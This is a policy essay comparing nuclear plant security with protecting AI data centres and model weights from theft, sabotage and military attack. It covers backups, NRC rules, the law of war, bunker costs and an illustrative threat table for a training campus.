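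The main weakness in this argument is that somebody has to carry out each of the later steps. Radiation spreads on its own after a reactor's containment fails, but someone who steals weights still needs chips, skills and usually some physical materials, such as plutonium for a nuclear bomb, and the police may intervene at any stage. The nuclear experts Lackner and Kara consulted thought AI would mostly speed up existing ways of attacking a nuclear site, and some weren't sure how much the latest models added.

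That reply is weaker for biological or computer attacks, where the materials are easier to get. How much harm a theft could cause therefore depends on the model. If the model is capable enough, it seems right to treat the worst outcome as comparable to a nuclear disaster, even though the theft would lead to it less directly and with less certainty.

This view would justify very demanding protection against theft. It is a much weaker reason to build a data centre that can survive a missile, since destroying the only copy of a dangerous model makes misuse less likely. The exception is an attack that makes theft easier, because guards may evacuate and alarms may fail while drives holding the weights remain in the wreckage. Encryption would still protect those drives if the thief couldn't get the keys.

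### Three copies

Model weights can be copied, so an owner with a backup elsewhere can recover them after losing a building, whereas no backup can undo the harm that a destroyed reactor does to people living nearby. Keeping more copies also increases the risk of theft. A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off between losing the weights and having them stolen.

Suppose that, over some period, an enemy destroys any given site with probability 0.2 and thieves rob it with probability 0.05. Suppose too that these events are independent, so that what happens at one site says nothing about the others. An owner with three copies, each at its own site, loses them all only if the enemy destroys all three sites:

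0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

But a thief needs only one copy. The probability that all three sites avoid theft is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.857, so the probability of at least one theft is about 0.14.

| Copies, each at its own site | Chance of losing every copy | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.098 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.143 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.226 |

A second copy cuts the chance of total loss by 0.16 and adds about 0.05 to the chance of theft. A third adds nearly as much theft risk as the second but cuts the chance of total loss by only 0.032. An owner who considers a theft as bad as losing everything should stop at two copies. One who considers a theft four times as bad should keep a single copy and accept the risk of losing it with the building.

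The calculation also assumes that every site is equally well protected, but a real thief would look for the weakest. If the third site had a 0.15 chance of theft, the chance of at least one theft would rise from 0.14 to 0.23.

The least realistic assumption is that the sites' losses are independent, because one war can bring missile strikes on several sites, whereas fires in different cities are usually unrelated. Suppose half of each site's 0.2 risk comes from a war in which the enemy destroys all three sites. The chance of losing every copy is then at least 0.1, more than twelve times the earlier figure. In a similar case, AWS permanently lost some customers' data after strikes on several buildings.

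Distance between sites doesn't protect the copies from sabotage or accidents if the sites share a weakness. One administrator's password may be enough to erase every copy, and a faulty update could damage all of them at once. But a shared weakness can reduce the theft risk that extra copies add. If the same stolen password opens all three sites and there is no other way in, the thief gains little from the second and third copies, and the chance of a theft stays near 0.05. Separate passwords and staff protect better against sabotage, but they also give a foreign intelligence service more people to bribe.

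If an owner's only large computing site burns down, copies of the weights stored elsewhere preserve the model but don't replace the chips, so the owner may have nowhere to run it at full scale.

For reactors, the same calculation shows that extra sites increase the chance of a radiation release. Suppose three reactors each have a 0.2 chance of destruction and, in the worst case, destruction always releases radiation. The chance of losing all three is still 0.008, which may reassure whoever runs the electricity grid. But people living beside each reactor still face a 0.2 chance of a release, because a spare reactor in another state does not protect them, and the chance that at least one community suffers a release is 1 − (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), or about 0.49.

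### What the two have in common

AI facilities and nuclear sites also have much in common. Neither can move if the threat to it grows. Both take years to build, need a lot of power and cooling, and generate public documents that an attacker can study. Lackner and Kara suggest that countries may need to reconsider how much they publish about nuclear facilities now that AI can piece scattered information together. The same question applies to data centres.

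AI facilities and nuclear sites also both depend on people with legitimate access. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires background checks, drug and alcohol tests, psychological assessments and continued observation of behaviour at power plants. Even so, in 2007 a television station broadcast video of inattentive guards at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, and NRC inspectors confirmed that guards had been inattentive repeatedly. The NRC concluded that the lapse had not significantly degraded security, but it proposed a $65,000 fine. An AI company with fewer rules has little reason to assume that its own staff will be more reliable.

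Severe attacks on either kind of site are rare, which makes it hard to learn from experience. Ten years without a known attack might mean that a site is well protected or that nobody has seriously tried. With model weights, it might also mean that someone stole them and the company never found out.

Above all, private companies own sites that hostile states might want to attack. Nuclear security addresses this problem directly by making the operator responsible for attackers up to a limit and the state responsible for the rest. This division is worth copying even where the contents of the design basis threat (DBT) don't fit, but it relies on institutions that AI mostly lacks.

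### Licences and tests

An American nuclear plant needs a licence to operate, and the licence carries security duties. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) covers several of these, including staff fitness, access checks, cybersecurity and protection against the DBT. No equivalent authority licenses AI data centres. FAI says that operators must either treat them as ordinary data centres or improvise controls without a proven basis, and that the industry lacks even a common vocabulary for events such as the theft of weights. A threat definition for AI can therefore be a recommendation or a contract condition, but for now nobody can shut a site down for failing to meet it.

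Nuclear security regulation is changing, so advice to copy the NRC is no longer clear guidance for AI facilities. The NRC has run mock attacks on power plants since 1991. In April 2026 the commissioners voted to phase out NRC-led exercises by 2028, after which operators will run them while NRC staff watch, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, said the NRC will still choose the target, and operators will make the scenarios more realistic because they know their plants best. The NRC will also stop labelling results "effective" or "ineffective", which Groom thinks will encourage both sides to learn from an exercise instead of trying to win it. Routine security inspections will fall from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170.

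In June the NRC went further and proposed replacing many detailed security rules with required results that operators could achieve in their own way. It estimated net savings of between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, nearly all for the industry. Its chairman, Ho K. Nieh, said in the NRC's *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* that the existing rules reflected the threats and technologies of the past. The Union of Concerned Scientists warned in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that owners could "dramatically weaken" their protection. The proposal was apparently still pending in October, when ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under the same presidential order.

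A rule can require a result instead of a method without weakening security, and a DBT is supposed to work this way, but someone independent has to check the result. The April vote lets operators run the most important check on themselves, which strengthens the critics' case against the June proposal. AI companies already choose most of their own tests, so an AI regulator would probably learn more from the older nuclear arrangement.

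### Secret intelligence and armed guards

A nuclear operator can receive classified information if it has the right clearance and facilities, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses secret documents to describe the weapons attackers might use. Operators must also report suspicious activity. They used to do this voluntarily, but their reports were inconsistent and often late, so the NRC's *Enhanced Weapons, Firearms Background Checks, and Security Event Notifications* (2023) made reporting compulsory.

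When IAPS published its analysis, most AI companies had no duty to report security incidents. IAPS cites a significant breach at OpenAI in 2023, when the company decided that the attacker was acting alone, without ties to a foreign government, and didn't notify the authorities. That may have been right, but a company is poorly placed to judge whether a hacker works for a state, and intelligence agencies can't check its judgment if they don't know about the breach. IAPS wants companies to share incidents and near misses with governments, and governments to share declassified intelligence in return. Without that exchange, an AI company has to guess at the strongest attackers in its threat definition.

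Guards differ even more. By 2014, NRC rules required at least ten armed responders at each plant, and the industry put the average guard force at about 75 people across all shifts. Under the U.S. Code's *Use of firearms by security personnel*, the NRC can let these guards carry weapons, including machine guns, even where state law forbids it. Power Magazine's *NRC Trumps Local Authorities, Authorizes Weapons for Nuclear Plant Security* reports that the agency has used this power to override local firearms laws for sites in New York and California.

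Guards need clear legal powers as well as weapons, because a guard who is unsure what the law allows may hesitate at the wrong moment. In an old letter, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission replied to Carl Walske, who had argued that guards needed a federal law to settle when they could use deadly force and how far they could pursue or search suspects.

The firearms statute covers only sites that the NRC licenses or certifies, so guards at a data centre don't get its exemption from state law. If an AI standard borrowed the NRC's test of what a private guard force can reasonably resist, it would require a data centre to withstand less than a power plant facing the same attackers. That lower requirement would reflect firearms law more than any judgement about how much protection the weights deserve. Congress could change this by extending the statute, but giving guards machine guns may not be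 the best first step for sites whose worst thefts happen over a network.

### Who pays afterwards

The United States has an indemnity scheme for nuclear accidents but nothing similar for people harmed by a stolen AI model. They would have to sue under ordinary law and show that the company's poor security led to their injury, which could be very difficult if the actions of several criminals and a foreign government came between the two. The threat definition therefore has to require some of the security measures that companies would otherwise adopt to avoid liability.

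The owner of a bombed data centre may also want compensation. In a blog post, Leeds Beckett University (2026) uses the strikes on Amazon to examine whether investment treaties could provide it. 2,660 such treaties are in force, and Amazon's sites in the UAE and Bahrain were part of a $5.3 billion investment in the region. A company normally brings such a claim against the country that hosts the investment, so Amazon would be asking the UAE or Bahrain to pay, not Iran. If such claims succeeded, host governments would have a financial reason to defend data centres, but the claims would not help bank customers who couldn't access their money.

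### Protection in the law of war

Article 56 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, gives special protection to dams, dykes and "nuclear electrical generating stations". An armed force must not attack a nuclear power station, even one that has become a military target, if the attack may release dangerous forces and so cause severe civilian losses. Zeith and Giorgou stress the word "may". The attacker has to establish that the danger is absent, and can't excuse the attack by pointing to a large military advantage.

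The protection ends only if the station gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. Supplying a national grid that the army also uses isn't direct enough.

Data centres have only the ordinary legal protection of civilian buildings. They can lose it by serving an army, though the attacker must still take precautions and avoid excessive civilian harm. An army that analyses intelligence on a rented server may therefore expose the whole building to attack, whereas drawing electricity from the grid doesn't expose the nuclear plant that supplies it. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, the United States and Israel hold that the attacker needn't then count damage to the civilian servers inside as civilian harm, but the ICRC disagrees.

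Storing copies of an army's data at several sites also protects each site a little, because destroying one brings less military advantage and makes the civilian harm harder to justify. Air defences may instead increase the risk to a data centre. Article 56 lets a state station weapons at a nuclear plant solely to defend it. No similar rule covers a data centre, so a missile battery there would be a lawful target in its own right, and a bomb that missed it might hit the servers.

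Article 56 gives nuclear sites limited protection. Muthukumar points out that its special protection doesn't cover research reactors and many other nuclear sites. The United States, Israel and Iran haven't joined the Protocol, so they are bound only by customary law, which requires particular care around such sites. Article 56 also didn't keep Russian troops out of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. The AEC can't have relied on it in 1967, because the treaty didn't exist until ten years later.

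Some states have made narrower promises. *Attacks on nuclear facilities* (2022), a paper from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, lists a 1996 African treaty and a 1988 agreement in which India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. The two countries exchange lists of these sites every year. The ICRC wants the rules in Article 56 to cover chemical plants and oil refineries as well, because attacks on them can also release something deadly. Rival governments could make a similar agreement about data centres, but they would have to base it on how many civilians depend on the centres' services, since bombing one would not release anything comparable. Supporters of MAIM would probably oppose such an agreement for the largest AI sites, because their plan for keeping the peace depends on each side believing that the other might strike.

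## Arguments for and against including military attack

Few people have argued at any length that a security standard for AI data centres should leave out military attack. The AI documents that omit it mostly do so without comment, so the full case has to come from nuclear practice and from scattered remarks about AI. It has five premises:

1. A private operator cannot defeat an army.
2. A standard should demand only what the people it addresses can do.
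3. Defence against armies is the state's duty.
4. Deterrence and the law of war make a military attack unlikely outside a war.
5. A demand that nobody can meet or test weakens the whole standard.

Even if all these premises are true, they show only that a standard shouldn't require a company to defeat an army. They don't justify leaving military attack out altogether, because a standard can cover an attack without requiring the owner to defeat it, as nuclear practice shows. US rules require the designers of new reactors to limit the damage from an airliner crash that nobody expects the guards to stop, and the IAEA tells governments to plan for attackers who are too strong for the operator.

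### What an operator can do against an army

The claim that reactor operators can't defeat armies comes from the AEC's 1967 rule, and the NRC later made a similar argument about hijacked aircraft. Kirkham and Kuperman criticise the NRC for excusing operators from preparing for terrorists on these grounds, but allow that the excuse might make sense for foreign armies. They call for combined private and public protection that matches the strongest credible non-state attacker, so they don't ask operators to plan for an army either.

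Some writers on AI have reached a similar view without relying on nuclear rules. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that proposed MAIM, argues that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. The Council on Foreign Relations observes that cloud customers in the Gulf may want a promise that the outages of March 2026 won't happen again, but that none of the big American providers there can reasonably give one.

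The point about hypersonic missiles, made in favour of exclusion, applies to the air force too. If nobody can stop such a missile, giving the air force the job of defence changes little.

The claim that operators are helpless is much weaker for smaller attacks. A military attack can be anything from one cheap drone to months of missile strikes, and an operator can prepare for the smaller ones. Nets may stop a small drone. Separate power feeds let firefighters cut the electricity to one hall without shutting down the others, and good drainage keeps firefighting water away from nearby servers. Both measures might have helped at Amazon's first UAE site, where power loss and firefighting water caused part of the damage.

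An attacker who sees anti-drone nets can send more drones, and a state at war probably has more to send. But an attacker who has only a few drones, or who wants to hide its involvement, may not be able to try again. An operator's preparations therefore become gradually less useful as the attack gets bigger. A rule that exempts operators from preparing for all military attacks also exempts them from taking the cheap precautions that would have worked against the smallest attacks.

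### What hardening costs

The most specific public figures for putting a data centre underground come from Larry Hall, who owns Survival Condo, a Kansas firm that sells bunkers. He told Jones that building in a bunker hardened against nuclear attack costs more than $2,000 a square foot in the United States, about twice the cost of building from scratch above ground. He estimated that it would take more than three years, compared with one and a half to three years for an ordinary data centre.

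At Hall's price of $2,000 a square foot, a shelter for an average data centre of about 100,000 square feet would cost $200 million, before energy, cooling and servers. Most of his clients want something smaller, so this figure is an extrapolation. It is a risky one for AI chips, which need far more power and cooling than ordinary servers. The cheapest facility his firm has priced was an existing 54,000-square-foot bunker for $45 million, or about $830 a square foot, but few AI companies could fit into one that size. If buildings covered even a tenth of the ten-square-mile campus first planned for Stargate UAE, putting them underground at $2,000 a square foot would cost about $56 billion.

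Independent cost figures are scarce. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), a think-tank report, says the United States needs to spend an additional $2 billion by 2030 on cyber and physical defences for AI data centres. Its footnote for that figure cites a property broker's guide to data-centre costs, and the report doesn't separate physical from cyber spending. Northern Virginia alone has more than 300 data centres, according to the website Defense.info. Split among just those, $2 billion would be less than $7 million each, which would not pay for much bunker construction. Reliable public prices for protecting a data centre against drones are even harder to find, although drones did most of the damage in 2026.

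Suppose a bunker adds $100 million to the cost of a 100,000-square-foot data centre, about the premium Hall describes. By a rough calculation, it is worth building if the chance of a strike during the building's life, multiplied by the value the bunker would save in a strike, is more than $100 million. The table gives the break-even chance for some invented values of what the bunker would save.

| Value of building and chips | If the bunker saves everything | If it saves half |
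|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10% | 20% |
| $4 billion | 2.5% | 5% |
| $10 billion | 1% | 2% |

The extra construction cost looks small next to the price of the chips the building would hold. The extra time is probably a bigger drawback, and the table omits it. A company that waits another year for its building loses a year of computing, in an industry where a model's lead over its rivals can disappear in months. Hendrycks and colleagues add that refitting an underground site would be prohibitively difficult, which is a problem for owners who want to install better chips every few years. The table also includes only the owner's loss. If a strike would hurt many other people too, a bunker could be worth building for society even if the chance of attack were much too low to justify it for the company.

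Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Jones that the cheapest protection is to store copies of the data in different regions. This is true for model weights, which fit on a few drives, but a complete backup of the computing power would need a second set of chips, costing far more than Hall's bunker. A company can avoid that expense by splitting its existing chips between two cities. It would still have half its computing power if it lost one site, but training a single model across both sites would be slower and harder to secure against theft.

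### Asking for more than the owner can do

The principle that a standard should require only what those who must follow it can do comes mainly from the NRC's private-guard-force test. Nobody seems to have defended this principle for AI. RAND's 2024 report leaves out government action, but only to limit its scope.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues already departs from the principle. It includes some requirements that approximate what governments can do where private methods may be insufficient, and it notes where the government may have to step in. For staff vetting, they first considered how capable the spies were and then asked who could provide vetting good enough to stop them, and they could take the same approach to missiles.

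A design-basis threat defines what a site's operator must defend against, which, as Kirkham and Kuperman stress, is a separate question from what the site faces. The government may believe that the credible threat is greater, and may or may not do anything about the difference. Kirkham and Kuperman think that confusing the two questions has led people to believe either that the NRC's design-basis threat is the worst that terrorists could credibly manage, or that the government already covers anything beyond it. They call both beliefs erroneous and dangerous. Writing down the whole threat and then dividing responsibility for it between the operator and the government would correct these beliefs.

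The Department of Defense sorts potential attackers on its nuclear weapons into classes by capability, so that it can specify which ones a base must protect against and which are a matter for the country's defences as a whole. Such a classification can include an army without making the base commander responsible for defending against it.

Dividing the threat between a site and outside forces is harder for AI data centres than for military bases, because the Department of Defense commands both its bases and much of the force that would help them. The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit group and cannot order military forces to defend a site. It could at most record that a site faces missile attack and that nobody has agreed to defend it. This would still be useful, because a customer or a government could see the gap before the site was built.

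### A duty without a force

The AEC considered defence against foreign enemies a job for the armed forces, and people apply this part of nuclear practice to AI most readily. Jesse Marks, whom Jones quotes, argues that data centres are no more vulnerable to ballistic missiles than oil refineries or desalination plants, which Gulf states have long defended. He asks whether governments will protect data centres in the same way or treat them as commercial property. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, by two researchers at the US Naval War College, says military planners need to consider how to defend the largest AI campuses.

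Both statements are about what governments should do. According to the American Security Project, no US agency is responsible for leading a national response to an attack on a data centre. The government recognises sixteen sectors of critical infrastructure, each with a lead agency, and data centres aren't one of them. No law or agreement sets out what obligations the United States has to privately owned, American-linked data centres abroad, although American companies are building them in several allied countries.

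The American Security Project wants AI data centres to become the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector, under the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). This would bring minimum standards, incident reports and a coordinator for the response. But CISA is a civilian agency without interceptors, so the change wouldn't by itself protect data centres against missiles. The designation brings more in Ukraine, where, according to the Atlantic Council (2026), cloud facilities designated as critical infrastructure get priority for air defence, guaranteed energy and access to international money for rebuilding. Priority for air defence doesn't guarantee protection, though, and Russia still hit several data centres in Kyiv in September.

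Someone must also pay the running costs of any protection. Kirkham and Kuperman mention a nuclear plant whose operator turned down free protective barriers from the Department of Homeland Security, apparently because of the maintenance costs. A company could likewise turn down air defence if it had to house the crew and pay for upkeep.

One case suggests that a duty to defend a site can deter attackers even when nobody is carrying it out. Al-Qaeda considered attacking a nuclear reactor as part of its original plan for September 2001, but dropped the idea because it wrongly believed that the airspace around such plants was restricted and that the military would shoot the plane down. It would be unwise to rely on this against a state, which can use satellites and spies to find out whether air defences are in place.

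### How likely an attack is outside a war

The AEC didn't argue that enemy attack was unlikely, so that premise has little basis in nuclear practice. For AI, the Modern War Institute comes closest to arguing it. Most American and Chinese data centres will be on home territory, which it says protects them from all but the most aggressive strikes. Supporters of MAIM take nearly the opposite view and expect a rival to bomb a project that is about to win.

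Defense.info argues that adversaries willing to strike data centres abroad have no reason to spare those in the United States. It points to Northern Virginia, where the data centres are a short drive from the Pentagon and CIA headquarters. But the United States has nuclear weapons and would retaliate, which gives adversaries an obvious reason not to attack. Iran was already at war with the United States when it struck data centres in the Gulf, whereas a peacetime strike on Virginia would start a war.

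Almost all the evidence from 2026 comes from war zones, so it barely changes the estimate for a country at peace. It matters more over the life of a building, because the country may not stay at peace. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has a 5 per cent chance of being drawn into a major war within 20 years. Suppose too that planners raise their estimate of the chance that the enemy would hit a particular large AI site in such a war from 20 to 80 per cent. The chance of a strike over the 20 years then rises from 1 per cent (0.05 × 0.2) to 4 per cent (0.05 × 0.8), even though the peacetime risk hasn't changed. That is enough to justify the bunker for a $4 billion building in the earlier table, provided that the bunker saves everything and the delay costs nothing.

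These numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and the chance of war varies far more between countries than between sites in the same country. The calculation still shows that "unlikely outside a war" is a poor reason to ignore military attack when the building has to last through any war that comes. The law of war doesn't change this conclusion much, because every state that bombed a data centre in 2026 and explained the attack claimed some justification.

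States also prepare in peacetime for wartime attacks. According to the American Security Project, hackers linked to the Chinese government, known as Volt Typhoon, spent years inside American power, water and communications networks. American officials concluded that the hackers aimed to disrupt these services in a conflict over Taiwan. A standard that covers covert state operations but excludes military attack should still require operators to look for such hackers, even though the sabotage they are preparing would happen in a war. This is another reason not to define the exclusion by whether the countries are at war.

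### Demands that nobody can test

Nuclear security offers some support for the worry that impossible demands weaken a standard. Kondratov and Steinhausler, two critics of the design-basis threat, argue that when a country can't afford protection against the strongest credible attackers, requiring that protection leads officials to understate the threat. Kirkham and Kuperman, who report this argument, think even the NRC does this. They also cite a claim by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, that the Department of Energy adopted a more flexible threat policy after several of its sites couldn't meet the old one and didn't want to pay for it. If a standard required an AI company to survive a missile campaign, the company would have a strong incentive to understate the scale of the attack.

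If AI standards should leave out military attack because nobody can fully test defences against it, they should also leave out threats they already include, such as SL5's main adversary. No inspector can mount a billion-dollar state operation to check whether a site meets SL5. Supporters of SL5 accept weaker evidence, such as expert reviews and tests of separate parts, and could accept the same for military attack.

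Dividing security requirements into tiers helps keep an ambitious requirement from undermining more modest ones. Kondratov and Steinhausler propose three tiers for nuclear sites. The highest requires protection against the strongest credible non-state attacker, the middle one requires as much protection as the country can afford, and the lowest is a minimum that an international body would set. Where private owners can't afford their tier, the government must pay the difference.

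Kirkham and Kuperman object that nuclear terrorism anywhere could harm the whole world, and that public tiers would show attackers which sites are weakest. The objection about worldwide harm also applies to the theft of dangerous weights, because a copy from the worst-protected site is as useful as one from the best-protected. It applies much less to the destruction of a data centre, since most of the loss falls on the site's owner and customers. Revealing weak sites is a problem for both theft and destruction, though governments could keep each site's tier confidential.

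RAND's five security levels are already tiers, and they grade sites by the attacker they can withstand rather than by the owner's wealth. A company can pay professional hackers to test an SL2 or SL3 system regardless of what SL5 requires. Covering military attack in the standard separately from the five levels wouldn't affect those tests either.

Part of a requirement to withstand military attack is quite easy to test. An owner can switch off a whole site without warning the staff who run the service, then measure how much of the service recovers and how quickly. A harder test is to switch off two sites at once, which is realistic now that drones have struck two of Amazon's sites in the UAE. The same tests work equally well for floods. They wouldn't show whether a bunker could survive a bomb, but engineers can calculate that for a specific weapon, as they do for an airliner hitting a new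 reactor.

### The case for inclusion

Supporters of including military attack can rely on three premises:

1. Destroying a large AI site could do great harm.
2. Some AI standards promise availability, and an army is the attacker best able to take it away.
3. Protection takes years to build, and nobody can add it when the threat appears.

On this argument, standards should include military attack now, before companies build the next generation of sites.

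The American Security Project makes the best case that a military attack would do serious harm. It counts more than 440 "high-impact" uses of AI in the US public sector, where the system's output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect citizens or national security. It calls for "continuity of compute", or keeping the data centres behind such systems running through attacks and accidents. The Modern War Institute adds that a few enormous campuses that can't be moved, such as a $16 billion site in Michigan, will concentrate economic and military value.

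But the public needs the service, not the particular building. If another site can take over within minutes, a strike on the first mainly harms its owner. The American Security Project seems to agree, because it mostly recommends spare capacity, faster approval of power supplies and better coordination, and doesn't ask for air defences. However, it puts the share of data-centre capacity available at only 1 per cent and estimates that 60 per cent of the capacity planned for 2027 had stalled by May 2026. While this shortage lasts, customers of a bombed site may have no other site to move to. The harm would therefore be greatest in the next few years and could shrink as companies build more.

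The argument from availability binds only those who have promised it. Thiergart and colleagues have, and so has OpenAI. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes SL5 sites for running trained models, and gives its aims as the confidentiality and integrity of the weights, algorithms and data. An owner can reasonably choose those aims and accept that a missile would end the service. (RAND does recommend such sites for emergency response, among other uses, and people handling an emergency would presumably want the service to stay up.)

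A standard that lists availability among its aims need not require a service to survive everything, but it should state how large a loss the service must survive. A hospital with two days' fuel for its generators, for example, can make a sensible promise about power cuts without claiming that it could cope with a month-long blackout. Amazon's customers in the Gulf needed to know how many lost buildings their service could withstand, and some of them learned this only when they lost their data. A standard can't set that limit sensibly without considering military attack, which is the most likely way to lose several distant buildings in a week.

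Long building times are a strong argument for deciding early. For this reason, Thiergart and colleagues start with the slowest measures, and they want security to inform the choice of site. Their target is to have a bunker ready by 2028 or 2029, which already leaves little time. By Hall's estimate, a company that had started an underground site in March 2026, when Thiergart and colleagues released their draft, would finish it after March 2029.

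Long building times are a much stronger argument for simple precautions than for expensive bunkers. Choosing a location away from military bases, leaving space between halls and splitting computing power between two regions cost relatively little at the planning stage, and are nearly impossible to add later. They also help against many kinds of attack and accident. A bunker's design depends on assumptions about which weapons it will face and how chips will be cooled in ten years' time, and the owner can't easily change it if those assumptions are wrong. Burying the most important sites could also make a worried rival strike sooner.

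*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper arguing against a race to build superintelligent AI, suggests another reason to include military attack. Protecting a superintelligence project from spies would probably mean concentrating it in very few places, which would make it more vulnerable to a single military attack. The paper also suggests that a rival may turn to force if espionage fails. A standard that deals only with theft could therefore make a project easier to destroy and give rivals more reason to attack it.

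Better security against theft might provoke a military attack. This is probably the best argument for considering both threats in the same document, since it doesn't depend on the chance of a war in any particular country. It applies mainly to projects that might give one country a decisive lead, not to companies running customer-service chatbots.

### Different answers for theft and destruction

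The case for excluding military attack is mostly sound for a standard concerned only with theft. Bombing a building doesn't give the attacker the weights, so protection against missiles would be very expensive and do little to keep the weights secret. Attackers could take drives from the wreckage, but encryption removes most of that risk.

Seizure by troops is an exception to the objections about impossible demands. The Modern War Institute suggests that in an invasion of Taiwan, China might try to capture the AI data centres in the south of the island intact. No company could hold the building against such a force, but it could make sure the soldiers found only encrypted files by keeping the keys elsewhere or destroying them in time. The owner can afford this and an inspector can test it. A theft standard should therefore include seizure and require the weights to stay secret after the building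 is lost.

A standard that promises availability should cover military attacks that destroy data centres. The owner shouldn't have to defeat the attack, but it should have to keep the service running, or restore it within a stated time, after losing a stated number of sites. Someone must also be responsible for active defence. If a government has agreed to provide air defence, the standard can say so, and if it hasn't, customers should know. A standard that makes no promise about availability can leave out bombardment if it says so openly.

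This approach relies mainly on dispersal. In *When the Cloud Becomes a Target*, Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek (2026) likewise urge governments to prioritise dispersing data centres, treat them as critical infrastructure and stop relying on cybersecurity alone. However, when Ukraine moved much of its government data abroad in 2022, putting it out of reach of Russian missiles, the country became completely dependent on network connections that Russia could attack, as the Atlantic Council points out. A training run that needs every chip in one place can't be dispersed. Its owner can save the weights by sending checkpoints to another city, but will lose the computing power if the site is hit, unless it has paid for a bunker or persuaded a government to defend the site.

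## Writing a design-basis threat for an AI facility

Suppose an AI company is planning a campus to train its next model. The site is an hour's drive from the nearest city. It will hold 200,000 chips in eight halls and take cooling water from a small local utility. The company's current model, which hospitals and government agencies rely on, will run there too. A smaller site 800 kilometres away can take over some of the work. The country is at peace but has a powerful rival. The campus and all the figures about it below are invented.

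A nuclear authority would assess the threats, decide which ones the operator must withstand, and give the operator the result to design against. It would hardly need to discuss what it was trying to prevent, because everyone agrees that a reactor must not release radiation. A training campus can fail in several ways that need different defences, so its authority should write down the outcomes to prevent before choosing any attackers:

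- An outsider gets a usable copy of the unreleased weights.
- Someone alters the weights or training data, and the company releases the model without noticing.
- The company loses more than a day of training progress, or can't resume training anywhere within 60 days.
- Hospitals and agencies go without the current model for more than four hours.
- Staff die because they had no warning or shelter.

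A requirement that work must continue needs a time limit, or nobody can test it or estimate its cost. Restoring a service in four minutes takes a second site that is always running, while four hours may leave time to switch one on. The company can set the limit for its own training run, since it bears most of that loss, but hospitals, or a government acting for them, should set the limit for the services hospitals use. Customers abroad are easy to forget. *Data centre warfare* (2026), by the Digital Economic Security Lab, a research group at Aalto University, suggests that organisations in Central Asia, Belarus and Moldova use Yandex's email and internet-address services. These organisations have no say in how Russia protects its data centres.

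### A threat table for the campus

This table is an illustration that no authority has adopted. A real one would also give each attacker's numbers, weapons and skills.

| Attack | Must the weights stay secret? | Must work continue? | Who is responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote intrusion by a top intelligence service | Yes | Yes, on the campus | Operator, with warnings from the state |
| Insider working for a foreign state | Yes | Yes, on the campus | Both: operator limits access, state helps with vetting |
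| Armed raid by a small trained team | Yes | Yes, elsewhere if necessary | Both: operator detects and delays, police respond |
| A few small drones | Yes | Yes, with the loss of one hall | Both: operator shields buildings, state jams or shoots |
| Missile strike | Yes, even in the wreckage | Elsewhere, within the time limits | Both: state tries to stop it, operator recovers |
| Seizure by foreign troops | Yes | Elsewhere, within the time limits | Both: state defends the site, operator denies access to the weights |

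The operator has duties in every row, including those for attacks it can't defeat. A drone swarm big enough to wreck several halls should be classed with the missile, and the authority would have to set the number of drones at which the state takes on more of the work.

The threat definition omits attacks on outside utilities, which can stop the campus without touching it. In November 2023, hackers from Iran's Revolutionary Guard exploited controllers at the water authority of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and forced it to run the system by hand, according to the American Security Project. The campus operator could store a few days' water, but it has no authority over the utility's computers. A complete threat definition would assign responsibility for securing them.

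The response to an armed raid depends on local police, whom the facility's planners may not have consulted. Police1's *Protecting America’s data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*, an opinion piece by a writer with decades in policing and national security, points out that dispatchers will send whoever is available, from a few miles away. It recommends deciding in advance who can authorise emergency access and who coordinates with neighbouring forces.

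Suppose raiders set off the fence alarm and need 15 minutes to reach the drives that hold the weights, while police who could fight them are 40 minutes away. The site fails the standard nuclear calculation because the police would arrive 25 minutes too late. But if staff can make the drives unreadable in two minutes, the raiders don't get the weights. They may still wreck a data hall, in which case the operator would have kept the weights secret but would need its second site to keep the work going.

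### Destroying the keys

If the drives hold only encrypted weights, destroying the campus's copies of the decryption key is much quicker than wiping terabytes of data. Weights in use are harder to protect, since a chip has to decrypt them to compute with them. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that decrypt data only internally and resist physical tampering, but note that the security models for commercial chips exclude physical attack. Until such chips are available, staff would also have to cut the power to clear working memory.

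The company still needs a key somewhere else, or a false alarm could cost it the model. If one person holds the only spare, that person may be unreachable in a crisis or may give in to threats. A safer arrangement splits the key among five people so that any three can rebuild it and any two can't. Suppose each holder has a 0.1 chance of being unreachable, independently of the others. The company loses the key only if at least three are unreachable:

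(10 × 0.1³ × 0.9²) + (5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9) + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

The 10 is the number of ways to pick three people out of five, and the 5 is the number of ways to pick four. If each holder also has a 0.1 chance of giving their part to the enemy, the chance that the enemy gets at least three parts is again 0.0086. With a single holder, both risks would be 0.1. The improvement mostly disappears if all five live in a city that the enemy occupies, so some of them should live far away, perhaps abroad.

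Destroying the encryption keys does nothing about a copy that spies have already stolen. Troops who seize the campus would also have the chips, and perhaps researchers who know how to train the next model. If the troops come from the company's own government, staff who destroy the keys may be breaking the law. A government is unlikely to cover that case in its own standard, so customers who worry about it would need to address it in their contracts.

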